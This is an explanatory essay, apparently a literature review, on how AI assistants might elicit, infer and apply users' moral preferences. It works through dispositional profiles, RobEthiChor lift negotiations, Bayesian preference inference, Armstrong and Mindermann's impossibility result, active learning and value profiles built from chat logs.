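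This analysis has well-known counterexamples. For instance, a glass in thick packing is still fragile, but it doesn't break when it falls. Donati and colleagues respond by making the conditions more specific, and they assume that their model can include all the relevant ones. This is a respectable response in philosophy, but it is laborious in software because someone has to think of each condition and record it. As the list grows, fewer new situations will match it.

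### From an answer to a stored disposition

The designer begins with the world setting, a list of true-or-false statements about the circumstances. For the private park with ripe fruit, the statements are that the property is private, nobody is observing, there is access control but it is not active, and a desirable object is present. The respondent reads a short story about the park, but the software uses only this list.

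The designer then names the possible actions, here "grab" and "not grab", and rates each from 1 to 5 on consequences for others, consequences for oneself, compliance with social norms, and compliance with personal experience, in that order. Grabbing the fruit is (1, 4, 1, 3) and not grabbing it is (5, 2, 5, 4). These ratings depend on the setting. If the park were public, grabbing the fruit would be (1, 4, 3, 3), because it would conflict less with social norms.

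The first number makes more sense as a description of a typical person's reasons for each action than as a measure of the action's effects. Taking the fruit gets a 1 and leaving it gets a 5, even though taking it affects the owner more. But someone who leaves the fruit is probably thinking of the owner, while someone who takes it probably isn't. So the designer is partly guessing at motives before anybody has answered.

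The user says which action she would choose and rates the same four considerations as reasons for her choice. In the 2023 questionnaire, the third reason was personal experience and the fourth was respect for the law. Donati and colleagues reverse these two and broaden the law to social norms. If a user takes the fruit and answers (1, 5, 1, 5), this now means that she acted for her own benefit and from experience, and did not care about norms. In the old order, the same answer would mean that she took the fruit out of deep respect for the law.

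Next comes a consistency test, which compares the user's reasons with the designer's description. The software takes the smaller number in each pair and adds these up, then divides by the sum of the larger numbers:

similarity = Σ min(*uᵢ*, *vᵢ*) / Σ max(*uᵢ*, *vᵢ*)

Here is the calculation for the user who answered (1, 5, 1, 5):

| Reason | Designer's description of taking the fruit | User's rating | Smaller | Larger |
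|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consequences for me | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Social norms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal experience | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | | 9 | 12 |

The similarity is 9/12 = 0.75. Identical descriptions would score 1. Complete opposites (four 1s against four 5s) would score 0.2 rather than 0, because the ratings start at 1. Donati and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 in this example, so the answer passes.

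The software now stores the disposition that, in this setting, this user chooses (1, 4, 1, 3) over (5, 2, 5, 4). It stores numbers instead of the word "grab" so that the disposition can later apply to other actions with similar numbers.

But these numbers are the designer's. The user's own ratings (1, 5, 1, 5) were used only to check whether her answer passed the test. Two people who give different reasons and both pass therefore get the same rule, which loses much of what the ratings were supposed to add to a yes or no answer.

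### People who read the case differently

Another user would take the fruit because it will otherwise rot. She rates consequences for others at 4, consequences for herself at 2, norms at 2 and experience at 5. The designer's ratings are 1, 4, 1 and 3. The smaller rating in each pair adds up to 7 and the larger to 15, which gives a similarity of 7/15, or 0.47. This is too low, so the software discards her answer and learns nothing about her from this scenario.

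Her reason is good, and Donati and colleagues anticipate it. They imagine a variant with fruit lying on the ground, and suggest that the visible waste might persuade some people to take it. But in the original version, only 51 of the 625 possible sets of ratings for taking the fruit score above 0.7, so the model learns only from people who read the case much as its designer does.

The test would also exclude a person in an example by Donati and colleagues. She helps the clerk and gives her reasons as (5, 2, 2, 5), and they expect her to behave similarly wherever a single action can solve a problem affecting many people. Later they describe helping the clerk as (5, 2, 4, 1). The similarity between the two sets of values is 10/16, or 0.625, so the software would discard her answer if it used the threshold from the fruit example.

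An earlier version of the test, described in *On Representing Humans’ Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024), was stricter in some ways. It assumed a "moral oracle" that would judge whether an answer fitted its justification. The designer decided which reasons each scenario tested, and for the post office this was the effect on others. The oracle would accept someone who helped and rated that reason highly, or someone who left and gave it a low rating. It would reject someone who left and rated it highly. But a father who leaves because his daughter is waiting outside her school is also thinking of others, and the oracle would reject his answer. Anyone who took the fruit and gave the law a low rating was labelled "law defying". The 2026 model has no such labels, and it replaces the oracle with a formula that anyone can check.

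Some test is worthwhile because some people click through questionnaires without reading them. Keeping the fruit-saver's answer would also misrepresent her, because the stored rule uses the designer's description. If the software discards her answer, the assistant has no rule and can at least ask her. But the discarded answers will come disproportionately from people with unusual reasons. These users would gain most from a personal profile, since an assistant could serve the others fairly well by copying the majority.

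Donati and colleagues mention two ways to relax the test. One is to lower the threshold, even to the point where every answer passes. At a threshold of 0.45, the fruit-saver's answer would count. The software would then fill the gap in her profile with (1, 4, 1, 3), which wrongly describes her as someone who acts for her own benefit and ignores other people.

Individual maps are more promising. Donati and colleagues assume for simplicity that an action has the same description for everyone, but say the descriptions could be tailored in practice. Taking the fruit could then be (4, 2, 2, 5) for this user, and the stored rule would include her reasons. They do not explain where her map would come from. If the software copied it from her ratings, the test would compare each answer with itself and check nothing. A designer could instead ask her how she sees each action before asking what she would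 do. This would keep the test meaningful, but it would lengthen a questionnaire that already requires 65 responses.

### Using a rule in a new situation

If a new situation has exactly the same setting and described actions as a stored one, the assistant applies the stored choice. Such matches will be rare. For all other situations, Donati and colleagues leave the method to the system's builder. The assistant might do nothing, pick an action at random, or follow one of several candidate principles they list.

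Two of these principles cover cases where the list of options has grown or shrunk. Under the first, the assistant may repeat a stored choice if all the stored options are still available and new ones have been added. Under the second, it may repeat the choice if some of the stored options have disappeared but the chosen one is still there. Donati and colleagues give a counterexample to the second principle. Someone may take the apple when offered an apple, a peach and a pear, but take the peach when there is no pear. An assistant that repeated her first choice would give her the apple. Similarly, a traveller who pays €5 when the airline offers €0, €5 and €15 might pay nothing when the only choices are €0 and €5.

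When several stored rules could apply, the assistant might follow the one whose setting is closest to the present one. It could measure closeness by counting the statements on which the two settings differ (the Hamming distance). This treats every difference as equally important, so whether anybody is watching matters as much as whether the property is private. The assistant could instead compare the descriptions of the available actions, using something like the formula from the consistency test.

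In the queue example, Donati and colleagues describe swapping places with the man in the wheelchair as (4, 4, 4, 5) and doing nothing as (4, 4, 2, 2). The user has a stored disposition to choose something similar to swapping, so her assistant swaps. Donati and colleagues do not say which earlier answer the disposition came from, but it was probably the one about the post office, where the user gave up some of her time to help in a similar place.

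Suppose the assistant picks the action most similar to the stored description of helping the clerk, (5, 2, 4, 1). The similarity is 11/18, or 0.61, for swapping and 9/15, or 0.60, for doing nothing, so the assistant would narrowly choose to swap. Donati and colleagues do not make this calculation. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they do not prescribe choosing the most similar action, so the near tie does not refute their model.

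The assistant's choice depends heavily on the designer's judgement. Doing nothing in a queue surely complies with most people's idea of social norms, so another designer might reasonably rate it 3 for norms instead of 2. Its similarity to helping the clerk would then rise to 10/15, or 0.67, and the assistant would keep the slot. The designer's opinion about queues would have changed what the assistant did, even though the user's answers were the same.

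Keeping the user's own reasons would help in this case. The person who helped the clerk for reasons of (5, 2, 2, 5) gets a much clearer result, with a similarity of 0.72 to swapping and 0.63 to doing nothing. However, the consistency test would have discarded her answer.

Rules can also be applied in situations they don't fit. If the only stored disposition were the one for taking fruit, (1, 4, 1, 3), the most-similar rule would give 0.53 for swapping and 0.62 for doing nothing, so the assistant would refuse to help a man in a wheelchair because its user had once said she would pick an apple. If the profile also contained a more relevant rule, comparing settings first would probably prevent this error, since a park has little in common with a queue.

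For an unfamiliar situation, somebody has to supply the statements and the numbers as well. No designer has described the carbon box on the last page of this airline's website. A large language model could probably fill in the numbers, but it would have to decide, for example, how far paying €5 complies with social norms, when the user's friends may expect it and her colleagues may think it's a joke. The language model would therefore supply much of the moral interpretation, even though her preferences would come from her profile.

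Donati and colleagues plan to derive the general rules from stored dispositions using inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. This could replace a crude measure of similarity with a rule like "helps when it takes her little time". But thirteen scenarios yield at most thirteen examples, and the consistency test may remove some. Donati and colleagues also assume that a user is consistent in similar scenarios, and with so few examples, one careless answer could have a large effect on the rules.

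### When two profiles collide

The man in the wheelchair may also have an assistant, which may try to get the same slot for him. *RobEthiChor*, by Memon, Filippone and colleagues, addresses this kind of conflict with a system in which two robots negotiate on behalf of their users. In one example, two robots, each pushing a passenger in a wheelchair through an airport, reach a lift that can take only one wheelchair and its robot. One passenger, Alice, is an athlete with an injured leg. The other, Bob, is elderly, and his flight is about to leave.

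Each passenger has a profile of graded dispositions, simpler than those in the dispositional model. For example, Alice has graded how willing she is to give precedence to various groups at an airport: 2 for elderly people, 3 for injured people, 5 for people in an emergency and 2 for people travelling with a pet. She can set different grades for a hospital. Passengers also use an app to select the conditions that currently apply to them, such as being injured or afraid of crowds.

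The robots take turns to make offers. An offer is a claim to use the lift first, together with one or more of the user's conditions. The robot discloses one condition in its first offer and adds another each time it makes a new one, beginning with those that matter most in its own user's profile. The robot that receives an offer works out its utility by its own user's grades:

utility = grades for the other person's disclosed conditions − grades for one's own conditions

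If the result is above zero, the robot gives way. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer.

Bob's robot begins by disclosing that he is elderly, which is worth 2 by Alice's grades. Her injury and her fear of flying are together worth 4. The offer's utility is 2 − 4 = −2, so her robot refuses and discloses her injury. Bob's robot also refuses, and adds that he is about to miss his flight. The new offer is worth 2 + 5 = 7 to Alice, so its utility is 7 − 4 = 3 and her robot lets Bob go first. The robots never exchange the profiles themselves, and they delete the offers afterwards.

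If both robots run out of offers and neither gives way, they fall back on what Memon and colleagues call hard ethics, such as a first-come, first-served rule. In the terms used so far, that rule is a default and barely counts as hard ethics, since no law governs who enters a lift first. It is also the rule behind the rigid electronic queue that Inverardi, one of the system's co-authors, objected to.

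Memon and colleagues tested the system on two real robots, using profiles they wrote for ten invented users. They ran each of the 45 possible pairs four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital scenario. Repeated runs of a pair always had the same outcome. The robots reached agreement for 35 pairs (77.8%) at the airport and 33 (73.3%) in the hospital. For 16 pairs, the outcome differed between the two settings. One of these pairs was more detailed versions of Alice and Bob, who reached no agreement at the airport, but in the hospital Bob gave way to Alice.

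Negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 at most, which is fast enough for two robots at a lift. With much larger profiles of 100 dispositions and 100 conditions that all applied at once, they took 11.5 seconds on average, mainly because the robots exchanged so many messages. No real person has that many relevant conditions, and the invented users had no more than eight.

Every outcome matched the one a researcher had worked out by hand from the same profiles and a second researcher had independently checked. So the software does what its designers intended. The test can't show whether real people would recognise themselves in such a profile or be content with the result. Memon and colleagues say they had no real users' profiles to work with, and plan social experiments.

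### Whether the agreement is fair

In this system, "agreement" means that one side has given way, not that both have settled on a compromise. The best argument for calling this fair is that Alice gave way to Bob by her own standards; nobody outvoted her or told her that he mattered more. She had said in advance that she would let people in an emergency go first, and her robot acted on that when she might have been too shy or too tired to speak to a stranger.

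But the method favours people who care less about others. Suppose Carla has one condition, grades it 5 and grades every other condition 1. The other passenger's robot would have to disclose six other conditions before her robot gave way. She gets the lift if she meets someone generous, and the default of first come, first served applies if she meets someone like herself. She will therefore almost never do worse than under the default. Someone who gives high grades to everybody else's needs will often lose a place that the default would have given them.

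Generous people also give way more often in ordinary life, and many are happy to, but they can usually see when somebody is exploiting them and stop giving way. A passenger whose robot has conceded in under a second may not know there was anything to concede. Memon and colleagues' system keeps no record from one negotiation to the next, so the same passenger could give way at every lift in the airport. A simple tally that gave her some priority after several concessions would make the system fairer without exposing her profile.

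Adding up the grades creates another problem, because several minor claims can outweigh a serious one. Suppose Alice's only condition is her injury, which she grades 3. An elderly man with a dog would count for 2 + 2 = 4, so her robot would let him go first, even though she thinks an injury matters more than either age or a pet. Users also choose their own conditions in the app, and the negotiation uses these without checking them. An honest passenger could lose to one who claims conditions they don't have, and so could a passenger who prefers not to reveal an illness.

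The order of offers can also matter. If two people would each give way to the other, under the rules as written the lift goes to the one whose robot makes the first acceptable offer. Among the ten invented users, the outcome never depended on which robot started, but a larger group might well include such a pair.

Memon and colleagues relate their method to utilitarianism because it assigns numbers to outcomes and compares them, but the resemblance is limited. A utilitarian would ask which order did more good for Alice and Bob together. Each robot compares the two claims using only its own user's grades, and the results may differ so much that the passenger with less to gain goes first. Memon and colleagues treat fairness in allocating resources and negotiation among more than two parties as outside their scope, so the method leaves out a mother with a pram who has been waiting for the same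 lift but has no robot.

### Hard limits and negotiation at runtime

Donati and colleagues rely on fixed limits to stop an assistant from acting on unlawful preferences, but they don't specify how to implement them.

To apply the limits, a designer could remove forbidden actions from the list before consulting the profile, or veto them afterwards. Removing them first seems better, because it guarantees that the choice is permitted. The shorter list may not match anything the user has answered, but an assistant that has no matching rule can ask her. With a veto, the assistant needs a second choice whenever the profile selects a forbidden action, and a stored disposition records only the first.

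The limits will need exceptions. Donati and colleagues point to work in which engineers write social, legal and ethical requirements for autonomous systems as rules of the form "do A unless C is the case, in which case do B". For example, an assistant should keep its user's illness secret unless she has agreed to disclose it, in which case it should reveal no more than the negotiation requires. Someone still has to foresee the exception, and an assistant that applies a rule rigidly in a case nobody foresaw could do as much harm as one with no rule.

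Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious plan in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*. They argue that designers can't settle all the ethical questions before a system goes into use, because people's preferences differ, conflict and change. The system should therefore collect, revise and negotiate between these preferences while it runs, always within a "hard-ethics envelope" of law and safety rules. Designers would mainly specify the process, such as how the system takes in feedback, detects conflicts and enforces the limits.

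One example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules determine where it may fly. Within those rules, flying more often produces better data but may disturb wildlife and intrude on the privacy of people living nearby. The right balance could change with the season, or when a village holds a festival. A conservation agency, the drone's operator and the villagers may disagree about it.

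This is much harder than deciding who enters a lift first. Autili and colleagues want a negotiation that includes people who are affected but don't use the system, and that doesn't reduce privacy, fairness and sustainability to a single score. RobEthiChor, which several of them helped to develop, handles two users at a time and reduces everything to one score. The researchers also recognise that the fairness of the process depends partly on who takes part, how the system represents them and what they must disclose. For instance, if only villagers with smartphones could express a preference, the drone might end up over the houses of those without one.

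Autili and colleagues say they offer a research agenda and no concrete solution. The main danger in the plan, which they raise as a question, is that people could manipulate a system that updates its ethical requirements from feedback. A fixed rule about flying over houses is crude, but the operator can't change it by complaining every day. Leaving more of a system's ethics open to negotiation gives more influence to whoever negotiates most persistently. They call for records that trace each decision back to the preferences and constraints behind it, which would at least let the villagers find out why the drone had changed course.

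### Whether people would accept it

Even an assistant that applied a profile perfectly would be of little use if people did not want software to make moral choices. Earlier research mostly suggests they don't, at least for serious decisions such as whom a driverless car should endanger. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* that people are more willing to accept AI for what they call moral compliance, which means upholding moral rules that somebody else has already settled rather than deciding what is right.

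In the first experiment, participants read about a company that wanted to make its athletic shoes ethically. Some read that an AI system called Evalu8 checked that the company followed its ethical standards, while others read that one of the company's executives did. The description of the work was otherwise the same. Among the 259 people in the analysis, intention to buy the shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. A second experiment, with 396 students, found similar differences for milk and T-shirts. A third experiment, about a bank, measured how appropriate people found the arrangement and how willing they were to use the bank. The gap there was larger, with an index of the two measures averaging 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the executive.

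Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the preference to motives. In the bank experiment, participants rated the executive's ulterior motives at 4.36 and the AI's at 3.02, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the effect. The setting favoured the AI, though, because participants had read that the company paid its executives according to its profits, which gave the human an obvious reason to overlook a violation. An independent inspector might have done much better. Nyilasy and colleagues chose this setting deliberately, because organisations introduce compliance rules to guard against self-interest, but it means the results don't establish a general preference for AI over people.

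They also don't transfer directly to personal assistants. The participants were judging a company's arrangements as customers, not handing over a moral choice of their own. People may also suspect a commercial assistant, or at least its provider, of ulterior motives. In a fourth experiment, participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 4.84 on average when they read that it had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines, compared with 2.89 when they read nothing like that. An assistant whose provider earned a commission on carbon offsets might lose the advantage that Evalu8 had.

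The distinction between compliance and decision still helps in thinking about what people might delegate. If the woman with the €100 ticket has written "pay carbon contributions up to €10", an assistant that pays €5 is following a rule she has set. If it gives up her place in a queue because swapping scored 0.61 for similarity to helping the clerk and doing nothing scored 0.60, it has made a moral decision, even though it started from her own answer. Nyilasy and colleagues' fifth experiment compares the two roles directly, but again for AI working on behalf of organisations. A similar experiment on personal assistants could keep the €5 payment the same, telling some users that it followed from their instruction and others that the assistant had inferred it from their answers about fruit and post offices.

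## Inferring moral preferences from behaviour

An assistant can also learn from what its user does, without taking any of her time. The usual method is to describe each option by the considerations relevant to it, assume that she gives each consideration a weight, and look for the weights that best explain her choices so far.

### From weights to probabilities

Marta, who would pay €40 to keep a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air, values the €5 contribution on her flight at €8. If she were perfectly consistent, she would always pay. People aren't, so most models predict only a probability, which depends on how much better one option is than the other. A common version is the logit model:

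probability of paying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value − price)))

The number β sets how closely her choices follow the difference. If β is 0, she is equally likely to choose either option, and if it is very high, she nearly always takes the option she values more. With β = 0.5, Marta has an 82% probability of paying €5 and a 12% probability of paying €12. When a choice involves more than money and carbon, the difference becomes a weighted sum with a term for each consideration.

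The assistant sees the choice but not the weight, so it has to run this calculation backwards. Suppose it thinks Marta is equally likely to value a tonne at €40 or at €10. At €10, the contribution is worth only €2 to her, and the probability that she pays is 18%. Paying is therefore about 4.5 times as likely if the higher figure is right, so when she pays, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of that figure from 50% to 82%. A real program does the same for a range of weights and repeats it after every choice.

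In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues applied a model of this kind to the Moral Machine's dilemmas about driverless cars. They described each outcome by abstract features of the characters it saved, such as being old or female, and estimated how much weight each respondent gave to each feature. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over choices that were close to even under the model. An assistant might therefore use hesitation as a clue to how strongly its user feels, although a pause before a payment may only mean that she was interrupted.

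### Learning from other people's choices

A Moral Machine session has 13 scenarios, too few to reliably estimate more than a dozen weights for one person. An assistant that books six flights a year for its user also has too few choices to learn from. Hierarchical models address this by assuming that members of a group are somewhat alike. They estimate the group's average weights and how much its members differ, then use the average as the initial estimate for each new person. That person's choices gradually move the estimate away from the average.

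Suppose users value a tonne of carbon at €20 on average, with a standard deviation of €20. A new user's choices suggest a value of €60, but each choice is a rough measurement, with a standard error of €40. The best estimate of her value is €28 after one choice, €40 after four and €52 after sixteen. If users were more alike, the assistant would need more evidence before concluding that she was unusual.

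Kim and colleagues tested this on data from 10,000 respondents. They trained their hierarchical model on the first eight judgements of between 4 and 128 people, then predicted each person's remaining five. They compared it with models that gave everyone the same weights and a model that learned each person's weights separately. The hierarchical model's accuracy rose steadily as they added people. The separate model didn't improve, because it couldn't use other people's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute part of their model's advantage to the individual weights and part to the group. This is good evidence for the method, though dilemmas about dying strangers are very different from everyday decisions like the carbon box.

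They based their model on *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), a paper on how children learn morality from so few examples. In that theory, a person gives weights to six kinds of relationship: to herself, her relatives, her own group, everyone, people with whom she exchanges favours, and the wider circle of people who cooperate. How much she values someone's welfare depends on which of these relationships apply. Someone who has seen her go out of her way for her brother can therefore guess how she would treat a cousin they have never met. For an assistant that answers messages, these weights would be more useful than a separate entry for each contact.

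Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report only simulations, with no human data. They simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups and a learner that watched up to 2,000 of their decisions, mostly by its own relatives and group. The learner quickly inferred the weights of those agents but remained very uncertain about the other group's. A commercial assistant could have a similar problem if few of its customers come from a user's community. It would start with an average that fits other people and would need to observe many of the user's choices to correct it.

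### One refusal and one train ticket

The woman with the €100 ticket has left the carbon box empty. Her assistant considers two explanations and starts by treating them as equally likely. Either she cares about emissions but distrusts offsets, or she doesn't care. Suppose that someone who distrusts offsets declines the contribution with a probability of 0.8, and someone who doesn't care declines with a probability of 0.9. The probability that she cares is now:

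(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 0.47

The assistant has learned almost nothing, because both kinds of people usually decline.

A month later, she takes a train that costs more than the flight. Someone who cares about emissions would do this with a probability of 0.6, and someone who doesn't would do it with a probability of 0.1. The assistant updates again:

(0.47 × 0.6) / (0.47 × 0.6 + 0.53 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84

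The train ticket is informative because it is six times as likely under one explanation as under the other. For a refusal, the ratio is only 9 to 8, so she would have to decline sixteen times in all to outweigh one train journey.

The answer also depends on which explanations the assistant considers. Perhaps she doesn't care about emissions but hates flying. Suppose a person like that declines the contribution with probability 0.9 and takes the train with probability 0.7. If all three explanations start out equally likely, after the same two acts the probability that she hates flying is 0.53, and the probability that she cares about emissions is only 0.40. The earlier figure of 0.84 was calculated correctly from an incomplete list of explanations, and nothing in the calculation shows that one was missing.

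### What behaviour cannot settle

She may have left the box empty because she was short of money or in a hurry, because the airline leaves it empty by default, or because she mistook the €5 for a booking fee. An assistant can tell some of these causes apart by comparing her choices on different occasions. If she pays in the week after payday but not in the week before, her budget probably matters. If she leaves every box as she finds it, ticked or empty, she is following the default.

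But knowing that she follows defaults isn't enough for the assistant to tell whether she is content to let airlines decide or would like to pay and keeps missing the box. The logit model treats mistakes as random, so they should roughly cancel out over time, but mistakes with a constant cause don't. If she overlooks the box on thirty flights because it is at the bottom of the page, the calculation with two explanations will treat these as thirty separate refusals and put the probability that she cares at 3%.

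Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which records how good each action is for her in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. Even an observer who already knew what she would do in every possible situation could not work out her reward function without further assumptions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that turns one into the other.

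If the woman never pays, for example, she may be perfectly rational and want the box empty. She may want to pay but be perfectly irrational, always choosing the option she values least. Or she may want nothing at all and leave boxes empty by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour on every flight she could take, so watching her for longer won't show which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the observer can't rule out the two absurd accounts by preferring the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. The absurd accounts are among the shortest, because each needs little more than a description of what she does. Reversing both her preferences and her planner also gives an account about as short as the original, so the observer can't even use simplicity to work out whether she wants to pay or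 wants not to.

A sensible account, with a realistic estimate of each of her biases, would probably need a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account was very short. The basic result, that any behaviour fits any preferences, doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

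People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires and which mistakes are normal. They call these "normative assumptions", because observation alone can't supply them. An assistant needs such assumptions too. It could assume that nobody wants to overlook a box, or that an angry message after a booking means something went wrong. Asking the user doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. But it is much safer to assume that she usually means what she says than to assume that everything she does reflects what she wants.

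### Weakness of will

The woman may believe she ought to pay and still decide not to when she sees the total. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and it is unclear whether an assistant should learn it as one of her preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inferring preferences from choices is often a reasonable approximation, but point out that failing to achieve a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. A logit model can describe her lapses in at least two ways that give the same predictions. It can give money a higher weight on the last page, or it can keep that weight constant and add a separate term for last-minute reluctance. If the lapses reflect how much she values money, the assistant should leave the box empty for her, but if they reflect reluctance, it should pay, because it can leave the reluctance out when it acts on her behalf. The designer has to decide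 which terms represent what she wants and which represent what gets in the way, because her record of payments can't settle this.

There is a good case for calling the lapse a preference. Anyone can say they care about the climate, and someone who says it for years without paying may just like saying it. Following her choices also stops the company behind the assistant from spending her money because it assumes her better self would approve. On the other hand, she may have delegated the booking partly so that she no longer has to face the last page.

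The steps she takes to bind herself are better evidence than her opinions or her lapses. If she tells the assistant in advance to pay, and doesn't cancel the instruction when the receipts arrive, she is treating her past refusals as failures. If she cancels it after the first receipt, she probably wanted the money more. Until the assistant has such evidence, it should leave the money unspent and raise the subject at a time other than checkout. She can donate later if the assistant guessed wrong, but the airline may not give her a refund.

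### What weights leave out

A weighted sum may also misdescribe how someone decides. Researchers in the kidney allocation studies described earlier mostly recorded which patient people chose. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* and asked them to explain such choices as they made them.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise changed the figures before weighing them. One cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not whether there were one or two, because the suffering would be enormous either way. A simple linear model can't represent this, because it gives the second dependant the same weight as the first. The same participant thought a difference of two years on the waiting list was too small to matter. Others thought that dependants mattered only if the children were young,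 so the weight of one fact depended on another. In difficult cases, some people decided by the single most important consideration, while others gave each patient points and added them up.

Of five ways of deciding that the researchers described, many participants said that giving weights to considerations best matched their own, but they could only say which considerations mattered more, not by how much. While explaining their choices, four people changed their minds about whether a consideration was relevant. An assistant that asks for reasons may therefore alter the preferences it is trying to record. Keswani and colleagues suggest that preferences people have thought through may represent them better, so this isn't always a drawback. Interviews can't prove that the rules people describe are the ones they follow, because people also find reasons for a choice after making it.

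Several of the same researchers later built a model that could learn such rules. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) divides a decision into two stages. The person first edits each fact, for instance by ignoring it, cutting it off at a threshold or giving less weight to large amounts, and then compares the edited facts. Someone who ignores contributions below €10 would treat a €5 contribution as zero, and then weigh paying nothing against helping the climate. Under stricter assumptions, the model reduces to an ordinary logit model.

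These models predicted kidney-allocation choices at least as accurately as earlier ones. Their main advantage for a personal assistant may be that users can read them. A user who sees "ignores contributions below €10" can say that it's wrong, but she can't spot such a mistake in the thousands of numbers in a neural network that predicts her choices equally well. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) had already proposed combining the two approaches, using machine learning on the Moral Machine data to help build a model that is both accurate and simple enough to explain people's decisions.

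### Choosing what to ask

An assistant that only watches has to wait for an informative choice, such as the train, but one that asks can pick its questions. To find out whether Marta values a tonne of carbon at €40 or €10, it should ask whether she would pay €5. The probability that she says yes is 82% if her value is €40 and 18% if it is €10. If it asked about €1 instead, the probabilities would be 97% and 62%, so she would probably say yes in either case and the assistant would learn little. Choosing questions by how much their answers are likely to reveal is called active learning.

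Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how well active learning works when people's behaviour doesn't match the software's assumptions. They simulated people with known preferences, asked each of them up to 50 questions, and checked how well the software then predicted 1,000 other choices. One method selected the pair of options for which the current model's prediction was least certain, and a Bayesian method selected the question whose answer would most reduce the model's uncertainty. When the simulated people had stable preferences, both methods led to better predictions than random questions did.

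The advantage often disappeared when preferences changed partway through. If there were only five considerations, the Bayesian method usually recovered and again did better than random questions. With ten considerations and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did about as well as random questions or worse, because they had relied on answers that no longer applied.

The methods also lost much of their advantage when the simulated people decided in a way that the software couldn't represent, for example by using "if … then" rules when the software assumed weights, or by considering many facts that the software didn't have. Random errors mattered less if they affected only the final answer, and the Bayesian method stayed ahead even when such errors were large. But if the weights varied from one question to the next, active learning helped only when the variation was small.

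Researchers have found that people apply thresholds, change their minds and give unstable answers, so real people may well cause several of these problems at once. An assistant could reasonably use active learning for a simple matter such as how much its user would pay to offset a flight. For anything more complicated, it should include some randomly chosen questions and check whether its model predicts the answers. If the model doesn't, the assistant needs a better one before it asks more questions.

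### Values in chat logs

Most users reveal far more about themselves in conversation than through what they buy. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, averaging 159 messages each. A language model then used the conversations to predict how each person would answer a questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values. Its predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers, but it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. This may be because people tell a chatbot about their plans and problems but seldom mention customs they take for granted.

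Some participants objected that the model had made too much of what they happened to say or had missed cultural nuances. But by the end of the study, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. This shows that a profile can be persuasive, but not that it is accurate. A user who finds her profile convincing may stop correcting it.

People present themselves differently to different audiences, which affects any profile that software builds from their messages. The system in *Value Faces* (2026) analyses exported chat logs and builds a separate value profile for each person or group the user talks to. In one example, the user expressed more concern for achievement, power and self-direction with an academic advisor than in other conversations. An assistant that read only the messages to the advisor would get a misleading idea of how this person treats their friends. Keeping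 the profiles separate is a sensible precaution, especially if the assistant will write to both the advisor and the friends.

*Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of values in conversations with a language model, took a more cautious approach. To protect users' privacy, it recorded only the values that users stated explicitly, not those that could be inferred from their choices. A personal assistant that followed this rule would learn more slowly, but its user could trace every entry in her profile to something she had said.

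### When to ask

A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the assistant does and the improvement is worth the trouble to the user. The woman with the ticket would probably decline the carbon offset box whether she distrusts offsets or doesn't care about emissions, so her reason matters little there. It could matter a lot when the assistant is deciding whether to book her a train.

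Suppose she would want the train if she cares and the flight if she doesn't. Suppose also that the wrong booking would be as bad for her as losing €10, and answering a question as bad as losing €1. When the probability that she cares is 0.47, the assistant's best guess is the flight, with an expected loss of 0.47 × €10 = €4.70, so it should ask. At 0.84, its best guess is the train, with an expected loss of €1.60, so asking is still just worthwhile. At 0.95, the expected loss is only €0.50, so it should book the train without asking.

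To make this calculation, the assistant has to estimate what it would learn from a question before asking it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a household robot that does this by simulation. The robot considers various preferences the user might have, uses a language model to predict how a user with each preference would answer, and works out how much better it could do the task with that answer.

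Asking a question can also help with later tasks. An assistant booking a hotel does not need to know which seat its user prefers on a plane, but the answer would be useful for her next flight. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies which unknown preferences are worth asking about for future tasks. In its experiments, asking about all of them was worse than never asking, and so was letting a language model choose the ones that seemed most worth knowing, once the researchers had counted the effort of answering and the personal information users gave up.

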